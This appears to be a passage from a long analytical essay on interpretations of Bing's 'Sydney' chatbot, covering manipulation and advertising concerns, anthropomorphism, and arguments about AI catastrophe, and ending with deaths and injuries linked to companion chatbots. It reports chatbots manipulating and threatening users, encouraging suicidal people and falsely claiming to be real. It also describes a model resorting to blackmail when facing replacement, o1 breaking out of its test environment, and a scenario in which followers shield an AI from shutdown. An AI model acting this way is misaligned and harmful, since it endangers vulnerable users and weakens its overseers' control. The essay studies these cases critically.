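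Klein thought the important question was whom such a system would serve. Sydney had served Roose by giving him a good story, but it had embarrassed Microsoft. Klein expected Microsoft to fix that soon, and he expected the fixed version to serve Microsoft. Mitchell told him in an interview that companies were forcing the technology into search because they made the most money from search advertising. Roose had described Sydney's personality as "very persuasive and borderline manipulative", and Klein observed that advertising is also persuasion and manipulation. He was therefore less frightened of Sydney than of a calm, well-behaved Bing that held a lot of his personal data and used it on behalf of the highest bidder.

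Klein acknowledged an obvious objection from Tim Hwang, a former director of a Harvard and MIT programme on AI ethics, who had argued in a book that digital advertisements mostly don't work. Klein responded by asking what would happen if they started to work much better. Sacasas gave a reason to think they might, which was that a chatbot trained on someone's profile, unlike a targeted advertisement, can address that person directly and respond to what they say. He had been somewhat sceptical of the strongest claims about data-driven manipulation, which makes his concern more persuasive.

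Sydney itself is poor evidence for any of this. It sold nothing, it damaged Microsoft's reputation for a week or two, and its most sustained attempt at persuasion failed. Klein bases his forecast on business incentives, so his argument would be about as strong if Roose's conversation with Sydney had never happened.

Part of Klein's forecast now looks reasonable. He wrote that these systems were expensive and that the free demonstrations would end. *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations* (Mooij and Puri, December 2025) discusses advertising in chatbots as a question of manipulation under the EU's AI Act, and starts from the fact that OpenAI was operating at huge losses. Evidence of harm has been harder to find. The OECD's *Potential Manipulation by AI Chatbots Raises Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, covers several articles that warn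 of chatbots using private data to personalise their persuasion, but notes that the articles report no concrete incidents of harm yet. The entry is an AI-generated summary of one group of articles, so it doesn't prove that nobody has been harmed. But three years after Klein, people were still making the argument as a prediction.

Klein said he would feel better about an AI helper that charged a monthly fee than about one that seemed free but sold his data. This suggested remedy looks weaker now, because a company that charges lonely people by the month has its own reasons to keep them attached. Replika, the companion chatbot, already sold subscriptions that included erotic exchanges. In *Sassy AIs are not the problem*, Mark Hurst (2023) describes one of its advertisements, in which a boulder labelled "Not having a girlfriend" hangs over a human figure, and role-play and explicit pictures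 from Replika hold the boulder up.

Hurst, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, had made a blunter version of the commercial argument on 17 February. He called the chatbot's personality a "funhouse mirror" of emotions in the text it had learned from. He thought the real problem was that about half a dozen companies wanted to use chatbots to extend their "empires of surveillance and manipulation". He did not describe how a chatbot would do this, so Klein's column is more useful.

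### The habit of seeing a person

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who directs an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, focused on human psychology. In *The ChatGPT choice*, an essay of 15 March, Eisikovits (2023) argued that people should worry less about whether machines have minds than about why they find it so easy to imagine that machines do. He noted that people name boats and storms, and that some elderly people in Japan come to see the robots that help care for them as their own children, although those robots neither look nor talk like people. He argued that a system that talks fluently would encourage this tendency much more. He could easily imagine other Bing users asking Sydney for guidance on important decisions, or becoming attached to it.

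Eisikovits also called ChatGPT and similar programs "sophisticated sentence completion applications – nothing more, nothing less". His argument doesn't depend on that description, because people who treat a simple program as a friend are unlikely to stop when it becomes more capable.

It is less clear how much of the harm comes from projection. If the only problem were a false belief that the chatbot has a mind, telling people the truth should solve it. But Roose already knew it had no mind and still lost sleep. Robertson, who also knew this, and many other users enjoyed Sydney as an impression of a moody human, apparently without harm.

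Sacasas suggested that loneliness might account for the difference. Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to ELIZA could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but Sacasas wondered whether the problem was really that lonely people found it hard to resist the illusion that somebody was listening to them with care. On that view, labelling the chatbot as a machine would do little for the people most at risk, because they already know what they are talking to and want the conversation regardless.

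Emphasizing human psychology also risks excusing companies. Klein noticed this risk. He wrote that AI researchers get annoyed when journalists attribute emotions to their systems, but they "are the ones who have anthropomorphized these systems". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the related point that human-like language in policy can shift perceived responsibility away from developers. Eisikovits mostly avoided this problem. He called chatbots a "potentially predatory technology" and did not trust companies to set their own limits.

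### Who connected Sydney with companion chatbots

The first press report of a suicide linked to a chatbot appeared at the end of March 2023. Several people had already connected Sydney with companion chatbots, though for quite different purposes.

Olson compared Bing with Replika to make Bing look worse. Millions of people had already had emotional conversations with romantic chatbot partners on such apps, and Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, admitted that its chatbot occasionally produced disturbing messages when users tricked it. Olson complained that Bing was supposed to be a source of information and "not a relationship app", but she did not predict that people would get hurt using relationship apps.

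Hurst and Sacasas both wrote about Replika, which had stopped responding to users' sexual advances that same month after a legal challenge in Italy. Many users were distraught. One said it was "like losing a best friend", and the moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. Another user, whom Hurst quotes, said the change had shown people that their refuge was artificial because it was "controlled by people".

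Losing the chatbot's affection hurt these users, so their distress is not itself evidence of manipulation. But it shows how much power such an attachment gives to whoever runs the chatbot. Hurst used the episode to show that some people want to believe a chatbot is alive. Sacasas went further and predicted that convincing chatbots, once as common as search bars, would amount to a social experiment with "possibly tragic results".

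Thompson expected Google and Microsoft to back away from anything like Sydney, but thought that some other company would work out how to sell it "without the chains". He said this was the product he wanted. He wasn't sure people were ready for it, but he didn't dwell on the harm. In a sense the product already existed, since Replika was selling affection to its subscribers. Sydney added a fluency that could hold the attention of a seasoned technology analyst for an evening.

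Eisikovits's and Véliz's essays also came out before the death was reported. Véliz's called manipulative technology "an ethical scandal waiting to happen". The earliest warning, which Marcus wrote in August 2022 for WIRED's predictions for the coming year, had nothing to do with Sydney. He pointed back to it after the news from Belgium. Sydney made the danger easier for other people to imagine, but a well-informed observer could foresee it without that example.

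### Sydney as a precedent

The Belgian case quickly shifted attention from Microsoft to smaller companies. On 28 March 2023 the newspaper La Libre Belgique published *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, an interview by Pierre-François Lovens (2023) with Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School. She also co-wrote an open letter on manipulative AI with other Belgian scholars that year. She said companies complained that users manipulated chatbots into making mistakes, but that to her knowledge "it is chatbots that manipulate users". As an example, she gave a chatbot's claim to remember an earlier conversation, which she called a lie.

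De Ketelaere thought people should worry more about obscure developers who "play with the minds of fragile people" than about OpenAI and Microsoft, which in her view could not risk doing whatever they liked. She said this only six weeks after Sydney's threats, so not everyone who feared manipulation saw Microsoft's chatbot as the model case. Her faith in the larger companies now looks generous. She wanted the EU to put chatbots that manipulate people in its "high risk" or "unacceptable" category.

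The American consumer group Public Citizen brought the four arguments together in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report published on 26 September 2023. The group argued that businesses were designing chatbots to seem as human as possible because people trust and like such chatbots more, which is valuable to anyone with something to sell. It also said that young people, older people and people with mental illness were at greater risk, and that even a chatbot clearly labelled as artificial could lead users to sense a mind behind it.

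The report is most helpful on design, where it lists features that make a chatbot seem human, including first-person pronouns, expressions of emotion, personal opinions and hesitations such as "um", and notes that a company can remove all of them. Public Citizen also responds to the objection that human-like behaviour simply comes with the training text. It argues that companies already pay contractors to reduce abusive and biased material from the same source, so they could also pay to reduce human-like behaviour.

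The report uses Sydney more loosely. It puts Roose's evening first in a list of signs that things were "already getting weird – and dangerous". The list goes on to a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, which a Replika chatbot had allegedly encouraged, and to the Belgian death. Roose had felt unsettled and frightened. Putting his case first suggests a progression, but the report does not show that the same mechanism operated in each case.

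Medical writers have since used Sydney in much the same way. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, a 2025 study, cites the Roose exchange as a caution about chatbots, alongside the Belgian death and a Replika chatbot that had advised a user to die. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper, argues more specifically that mental health risks build up over a conversation, and notes that the disturbing material in the Bing session came late. This fits both the transcript and Microsoft's own explanation.

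In October 2025 the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ms Ramos, surveyed reported harms from about thirty chatbots in Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots*. They put Sydney under the heading "Anthropomorphism", as an example of how well chatbots imitate emotion and produce it in people. They report no injury from Sydney, though they describe several in the entries on suicide and psychosis. They also make the design argument in an extreme form, claiming that maximising engagement has been the highest priority in all programming of language models. Their source is a consultancy's guide to analysing referral rates, which can't support so sweeping a claim.

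The entry straight after Sydney's, headed "Going rogue", describes a test in which a model from the AI company Anthropic responded with blackmail to the prospect of being replaced. It predicts that chatbots will become "much more dangerous to humanity" as they gain power. Like Roose, Frances and Ramos held both concerns, and they evidently saw no conflict between them.

### Critics who had other harms in mind

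Several writers dismissed the frightening version of the Sydney story without adopting the manipulation reading. Rebecca Watson, in Skepchick's *What’s ACTUALLY Scary about Bing’s “Artificial Intelligence”*, worried about misinformation. She imagined a ten-year-old who asks a chatbot about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and gets a conspiracy theory in reply. She also wrote that Roose told the chatbot to pretend it was evil, which overstates his prompt. He had asked it to describe a shadow self, a strongly leading request but one that leaves more of the answer to the chatbot.

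Toby Walsh's article of 20 February 2023, *Gaslighting, love bombing and narcissism*, is more concerned with truth than with manipulation, despite its title. Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, Australia, mentions the threats and the attempt to break up a marriage. But the "much bigger game" for him was what would happen to truth if people relied on search engines that produce whatever is probable.

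The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticised the press. Pixel Envy's *Journalists Keep Anthropomorphizing A.I.* links to a short piece they wrote that February and concludes that reporters should be wary of being charmed by a chatbot's pseudo-human qualities. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism is breaking our ability to judge AI* describes a later example of the habit. News organisations around the world reported an apology by Grok, another chatbot, as if it were a company statement, when a user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, argue that anthropomorphic language helps large companies control the debate about regulation.

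This criticism also applies to parts of the manipulation reading. "Sydney gaslit a user" has a chatbot as its subject, and Olson wrote that Bing was acting "like a psychopath". Robertson's version, in which Microsoft built a product that manipulates people, includes the company's role.

John Naughton was the most openly scornful of the alarm. In The Guardian's *Misplaced fears of an ‘evil’ ChatGPT obscure the real harm being done* (2023), he wrote that Roose's transcript had "ratcheted up the moral panic", including the idea that such systems might threaten humanity's existence. He thought people were ignoring the environmental harm of training and running the models.

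Naughton's title makes a claim about attention. Several other critics made such claims too, but they disagreed about what was getting too much attention and what was getting too little.

| Critic | What got too much attention | What got too little |
|---|---|---|
| Hurst | Suggestions that chatbots were coming alive | Surveillance and manipulation by large companies |
| Klein | What the technology can do | The business models behind it |
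| Eisikovits | Whether machines are sentient | Why people so easily imagine that they are |
| Véliz | Nothing, though misinformation got more, and rightly | Emotional manipulation |
| Watson | Spooky stories | Misinformation |
| Naughton | Panic about chatbots, including fears for humanity | Environmental cost |

Olson, Robertson and Edwards made no such claim. Frances and Ramos feared that language models were leading towards an existential threat. Sacasas mentioned this fear but said only that it was not his interest.

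None of these critics quite made the full distraction claim, that worry about catastrophe drew attention away from manipulation. Hurst came close. He thought talk of living chatbots was at best a "sideshow" and at worst a useful tool for the companies, because it distracted people from the real threat. But people can believe a chatbot is alive without fearing catastrophe, and many who fear catastrophe do not think a chatbot has to be alive to cause it. Naughton's complaint did include existential fears, but he was not writing about manipulation.

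Klein came closest to saying that fear of an AI catastrophe distracted people from business models. He described how AI researchers "obsess" over alignment, gave the standard story of a machine that destroys the world to make paper clips, and contrasted it with a "more banal, and perhaps more pressing" problem, which led him to manipulative advertising. But he blamed the neglect of business models on fascination with the technology and on splashy demonstrations that were not yet serving any particular business model, rather than on fear of catastrophe.

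## The case for reading Sydney as a warning of catastrophe

The people who took Sydney as a warning were worried that companies racing each other had released a system whose behaviour they had not intended, predicted or understood, and would go on to build much more capable ones in the same way. Few of them thought Sydney itself was like the machine in Klein's example of an AI catastrophe, which destroys the world to make paper clips, and some said outright that it posed no such danger.

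### From an unexplained chatbot to more capable systems

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney's behaviour was not "coded behavior". People imagine computers running code that somebody chose to write, he said, but AI systems don't work like that. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was still using Sydney to make this point in late 2025, when he spoke to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, he said, programmers can usually trace the fault to something they wrote. But nobody at Microsoft could find a line that set "threaten reporters" to true and change it to false. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, but they don't know why the final numbers produce a particular conversation.

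The same is true of a model that is always polite, but with Sydney the lack of understanding had visible consequences. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* that the absence of any clear explanation was "central, and disturbing". He argued that a company can spend a fortune on training a model and then only speculate about why it is polite or hostile.

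The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) collected many of the best-known examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members had long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Despite the title, he wrote mainly about his surprise at how badly the companies seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. He also raised a "scary hypothesis". Bing apparently ran on a larger model than ChatGPT, and failures like these might be harder to remove from larger models. If so, the problem would get worse as AI improves.

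Sydney turned out to be weak evidence for this hypothesis. In a comment under Hubinger's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern shared Willison's suspicion that Microsoft had skipped the training on human ratings, and guessed that it had rushed out an early GPT-4 in about two months. He later added that events had confirmed his guess. Another reader found this somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot that never had the usual training cannot show that the training fails in larger models. Gwern was not reassured, because users had already found many ways around ChatGPT's training.

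Microsoft may have been able to predict the problem. In tweets collected by Gwern, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of the product, called Sydney's behaviour "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible AI. But Microsoft had received complaints on its own forum and, reportedly, a warning from OpenAI. According to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, some researchers had also warned for years that chatbots trained on human writing would reproduce the bad along with the good. People could foresee that such a chatbot might turn nasty, though probably not that it would try to break up a columnist's marriage. Gwern drew the worrying conclusion that large companies will ignore explicit warnings when it is inconvenient to act on them.

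The evidence that companies were racing is stronger. Microsoft launched the new Bing just as Google was announcing a rival. *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he was "most excited about starting a new race". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger already worried about AI, thought it a bad sign that companies were behaving this way when the stakes were still low.

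The case ends with a forecast about later systems. Leahy called Sydney "a warning shot" and said it was "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous". Marvin von Hagen, the student Sydney had called a threat, was "scared in the long term", though not of Bing itself. He thought that once an AI could really harm him, humanity would have a problem too.

The companies did build more capable systems. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. According to Soares, developers have added new kinds of training since 2023 but still adjust the numbers without understanding the result. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superhuman AI with "anything remotely like current techniques" will kill everybody (quoted in Lawfare).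 Sydney shows that a leading company released a system it did not understand, but not that a stronger system would turn against people, or how.

### Influence over people as the route to disaster

A chatbot that can only write text has to affect the world through the people who read it. Leahy's first reason for thinking these systems powerful was persuasion: "It can convince people to do things, it can threaten people." He expected later systems to get better at manipulating humans and making plans. A contributor to *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that AI could manipulate and control people "long before it needs a robot army". One of Gwern's readers thought a dangerous AI would take over the world by seducing people rather than killing them.

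In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, a July 2023 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the most detailed account of how such behaviour might arise (Russell, 2023). Language models learn to imitate human writing, and people usually write for a purpose, such as selling a product, winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thought it reasonable to expect a model to learn these purposes as "modes", much as it learns separate languages from mixed text. Once something in the conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that serve that purpose. He suggested that something had activated the "marry me" goal in the conversation with Roose.

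This would explain how a system could acquire goals that nobody gave it. But the transcript fits the theory less well than Russell implied. He listed garden rakes among the subjects from which Sydney kept returning to love, although the request about a rake was the one that made it stop talking about love. Russell could answer that the search request had switched the mode off, which is possible. Even so, a goal that disappears after an ordinary request is not much of an obstacle to human control. Russell himself wrote only that models *may* be forming their own objectives, and that nobody had a way to find out what they were.

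He went on to describe harms on very different scales, in testimony that also warned of human extinction. He wrote that if hundreds of millions of people talked to chatbots every day, the effect on public opinion could be large and unpredictable. Hostility towards China might grow until nuclear war became more likely "for no good reason". Citing a news report about Replika, he also wrote that millions of people had been "seduced into relying on LLMs as their primary emotional contact", which left them vulnerable when a company changed the software.

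Russell's proposed remedies did less for emotionally dependent users. He wanted researchers to have access to chatbots to measure manipulation. He also wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they were talking to a machine, but Sydney's users already knew they were. His list of behaviours that should get a system withdrawn from the market included defaming real people, helping to make biological weapons and copying itself, but not putting emotional pressure on a user.

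Soares has since used a more recent case in much the same way as Sydney. Milmo (2025) reports in *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* that Soares said the suicide of Adam Raine, an American teenager who had spent months talking to ChatGPT, showed fundamental problems with controlling AI. Soares saw the case as a warning about superintelligence, while someone who holds the manipulation reading could describe it in almost the same words but would worry about similar harm to other teenagers.

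### Hilton's dissent

Benjamin Hilton also feared an AI catastrophe but thought Sydney was a poor example of the danger. He wrote for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling major global problems, and believed there was a small chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. In *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, he explained that the misaligned systems he feared would have goals and make plans to reach them. Staying switched on and gaining power would help a system reach almost any goal, an argument known as *instrumental convergence*. A system that followed this logic far enough might take power permanently.

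Microsoft clearly did not want its chatbot to threaten people, but Hilton doubted that the chatbot had any goal. He thought botched training was a better explanation. Bing had learned part of what ChatGPT had learned, and had learned it badly, so even its most threatening messages ended with smiling emojis.

He also doubted that the launch was good evidence of how companies would handle a really dangerous system. Bing could be cruel, but it would not tell people anything they couldn't easily find online, and his best guess was that companies would have more reason to be careful as the danger grew. He compared the launch to *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a 2014 video game famous for its bugs. He thought Bing did show that companies in a race may release products before they are ready.

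Hilton's argument about goals holds up well for Sydney, and Karnofsky's best guess was similar, that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". Later retellings can make the behaviour look more purposeful than it was. In a 2025 essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Is Too Unpredictable To Behave According To Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan reports that Sydney threatened to unleash a deadly virus and steal nuclear codes. Those ideas came up when Roose was pressing it to imagine what its shadow self might want.

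The argument is less reassuring about later models. Soares described a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason through problems, had to steal files from several servers. The testers had forgotten to start one of them. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the server and added a command to retrieve the file. Soares called this "the very beginning" of goal-oriented behaviour and said that such behaviour is a by-product of training a model to solve problems. If he is right, Hilton's reason for not worrying about Sydney does not apply to its successors, though the evidence for that comes from o1, not Sydney. Hilton also admitted in a footnote that he wasn't sure what having a goal means, and so could not be sure that Bing lacked one.

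Hilton's hope that greater danger would make companies more cautious is harder to defend. A company will be more careful only if it recognises the danger before release, and Microsoft had either missed the signs or discounted them. Hilton thought it unlikely that a company would build something catastrophic by accident, but he took the possibility seriously. He also expected competition to lead companies to release unfinished systems "whether they're dangerous or not", which is hard to reconcile with his hope.

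The comparison with a video game has limits too. A game's programmers can find the faulty code and repair it. Microsoft instead shortened the conversations, which kept most users from running into the problem but did not identify its cause. Sydney also told a user that he was unhappily married, and bugs in games do not usually produce personal claims of that kind.

### Unreliable control without goals

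If Sydney was only continuing a story, the danger depends on what the system can do. Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, buy things online and hire people. A system with those powers that slipped into the role of a vengeful machine might send a real blackmail letter because that was the likely next event in the story. The letter would do the recipient the same harm whether or not the system had a goal. Karnofsky also noted, in brackets, that acting out a story "could be dangerous too".

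Rare failures would also matter more in a more capable system. According to The Day, Microsoft said that 90 percent of conversations with Bing had fewer than fifteen messages, roughly the length at which the company said the trouble began. That is some comfort with a search engine, but a single bad conversation might be enough to cause serious harm if the system can spend money or break into computers.

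Mowshowitz described how a chatbot that only predicts text, and has no goals, could gain power through people's actions. He quoted someone who had never used Bing but had become reluctant to criticise it in public, for fear of angering it or a later AI. This person knew the fear was irrational and still felt "manipulated". Mowshowitz imagined a popular search engine that had learned from its training text to treat its admirers better than its critics. People and companies would flatter it to get better treatment. This would grow into a movement whose supporters would eventually protect the search engine from being changed or switched off. He did not think this likely, but wanted to show that it was possible.

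Most failures of systems without lasting goals would probably stop well short of human extinction. Such systems have no reason to hide their faults or resist correction, so their makers can step in after the first disaster, as Microsoft did after bad press. Mowshowitz himself wrote that if Bing had begun hunting down users, shutting it off would have worked. Unreliable control alone is therefore a good reason to expect serious accidents but a much weaker reason to expect extinction, which requires either systems that pursue goals or a great deal of human help.

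However, text with no goal behind it can still harm a distressed person. Hilton judged Bing's danger mainly by whether it might seek power or give out harmful information, and did not consider what its cruel messages might do to someone who was already unwell. His objection therefore weakens the catastrophe reading but not the manipulation reading.

Mowshowitz hoped that Sydney would work as a "fire alarm", since it frightened people while AI was still mostly harmless. Gwern later came to doubt that such alarms exist. He argued that because nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, anyone who isn't already worried can dismiss it as a minor bug that the company quickly fixed. Calling something a warning shot is therefore "a conclusion, not a fact". Hilton and Leahy are an example, since they knew much the same facts but one saw buggy software and the other saw a warning. Karnofsky expected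 Bing to become less strange, because changing a model's behaviour is much easier than understanding it, and he feared that such an easy fix would falsely reassure people.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose comment Mowshowitz reproduced, thought it was probably a mistake to call most of Hubinger's examples misalignment. When a model writes that its rules matter more than a user's safety, that does not show that it has rules or would hurt anyone to protect them. Wentworth said Sydney was making "a whole big dramatic show" of being misaligned while doing little harm. He would have counted as misalignment text that caused real harm, or that the system had shaped to cause it, such as text that drives someone to suicide. By the end of March, the press was reporting a death in Belgium that might meet that standard.

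## Deaths and injuries linked to companion chatbots

The death in Belgium became public on 28 March 2023, less than six weeks after Roose's column about Sydney. Four other cases have since been regularly cited in arguments about companion chatbots, although one ended in an arrest rather than a death and another involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. Somebody kept the messages in all five cases, so it is usually possible to establish what the chatbot wrote, but much harder to establish what effect it had.

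### The Belgian man and Eliza

According to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), which calls the couple Pierre and Claire, the man was in his thirties and had two young children. He worked as a health researcher and had broken off a doctorate. For about two years he had been growing more anxious about climate change. He withdrew from his family, became very religious, and came to believe that only technology and AI could solve the problem.

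Pierre began talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app, six weeks before his death, and typed to it morning and evening. Marcus pointed out that the chatbot used GPT-J, an openly available model, although some headlines called it ChatGPT. La Libre, which read the conversations, found that Eliza almost never contradicted him and seemed to push him further into his worries.

Some of the messages went well beyond agreement. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. It promised to stay with him forever and wrote of Claire, "I feel that you love me more than her." Sydney had made much the same claim to Roose, probably within a few weeks of this conversation, and Roose had argued with it.

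Pierre eventually offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet. In their last exchange the chatbot asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner, and whether he still wanted to join it. In the lines that La Libre printed, the chatbot never suggested that he talk to anyone else.

Claire was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he had seen occasionally agreed. But he had also had a bad period a year earlier, long before he found the app. Claire persuaded him then to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him.

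Marcus, who had predicted a death of this kind, published answers to questions about the case the following week. He called causality "murky" and said the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible, because the man was already vulnerable. His main complaint was that the chatbot asked questions no competent psychiatrist would ask, when a professional reading the same conversation might have recognised an imminent risk and urged immediate care. He expected more such cases, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", because companies were releasing chatbots so quickly and with so little regulation, but he thought misinformation, cybercrime and lost jobs would probably do more damage to society.

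Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* reports that Chai's founder told La Libre his team was working on safety, and that the app began to direct users who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death a grave precedent and wanted to establish who was responsible. Neither outlet reported a lawsuit.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika

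Chail's case is older than Sydney. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow. He was 19, and he told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He hurt nobody. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, four days before Microsoft released the new Bing.

The evidence here is better than in the other cases, because a judge heard three psychiatrists over six days and explained publicly which evidence he accepted. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021. Chail had applied for military and police jobs to get closer to his target, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so the app cannot have given him the idea.

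He created a companion called Sarai on Replika, and within days he told it that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so. When he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On the last evening, it agreed that they would be united in death. But on 11 December, after he said that he would probably die, it had replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.

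Chail later told police that he remembered this remark while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted this. The chatbot reassured an armed man about his timing and also gave him his reason to stop, so its replies seem more like warm answers to individual messages than parts of a plan. The company advertised roughly this, with a slogan that ended "Always on your side," as quoted by Medicine Hat News at the time of the sentencing.

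The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but less about the chatbot's effect on him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did not think Chail was psychotic, but agreed that the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by December and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill.

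Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, beginning in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and a further five years on licence. Only Chail was on trial, and the judge made no finding about the company behind Replika.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Character.AI let people talk to ready-made characters or invent their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died by suicide in early 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October.

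Roose reported the case for the New York Times the same month, twenty months after Sydney had declared its love to him. Unlike Roose, the boy had welcomed such declarations. According to Roose, Setzer knew that the character was not a real person, and it had at one point told him not to talk like that when he wrote about suicide.

The best-known messages in the case came just before Setzer's death. Movieguide's *Google, Character.AI to Settle Wrongful Death Suit* reports that he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the chatbot answered, "please do, my sweet king." KEYT, a California television station, also reports from court documents that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home." The line is ordinary in a fantasy romance, and the model may have been continuing the scene. It is terrible because Setzer had written earlier about suicide, and a person who knew that would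 have asked him what he meant.

Garcia's other claims are allegations. She says that the relationship made her son withdraw from his family and that the company neither offered help nor told his parents when he mentioned suicide. She also says that the chatbot presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, according to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Her legal case concerned the company's decisions rather than the character's motives. She argued that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous and that the company had failed to warn people, as K-12 Dive reports.

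Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms, before any jury had considered the argument. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The judge then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

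### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later, on 12 October 2026. It filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its rescue or sale. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell, license or otherwise dispose of all or nearly all its assets.

In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company less than three weeks old, won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. It bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to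 some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. As of 5 December 2026, neither sale was final, and the court was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block Character.AI's sale of user data. The dispute is mostly about chat histories, which the attorneys general say come from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI tried to conceal who was behind the buyer until a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

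Character.AI replies that this is not a sale of user data to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and needs the histories so that people can keep talking to their characters. The company also promises that no under-18 accounts will transfer, but it can ensure this only if it knows which accounts belong to minors. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company in January, alleging among other things that its restriction on open-ended chats for minors covered only users who reported being under 18. If the company sorts accounts for the sale in the same way, the account of a child who claimed to be an adult will also transfer.

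Ezra Klein worried in 2023 about what chatbots would do with personal data, but he did not foresee an auction of a chatbot together with what people had confided to it. For users attached to a character, a sale without their chat histories might be worse, because they would lose the character much as Replika's users lost theirs in February 2023.

### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the only accidental death of the four. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had never fully recovered his concentration after a stroke. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

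Meta itself created the Big sis Billie persona, a variant of one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, for a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Wongbandue's first message to it was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for a romance. It said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". When he suggested that they wait and meet first, it proposed a visit that weekend. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Then it gave him an address in New York and a door code.

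On 25 March his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, his wife hid his phone, and the family called the police. He left anyway and fell near a car park while hurrying in the dark to catch a train. He died of his injuries three days later.

A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name, beside a blue tick that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. His daughter asked why the chatbot had to lie, and thought he would probably have stayed at home if it had not claimed to be real.

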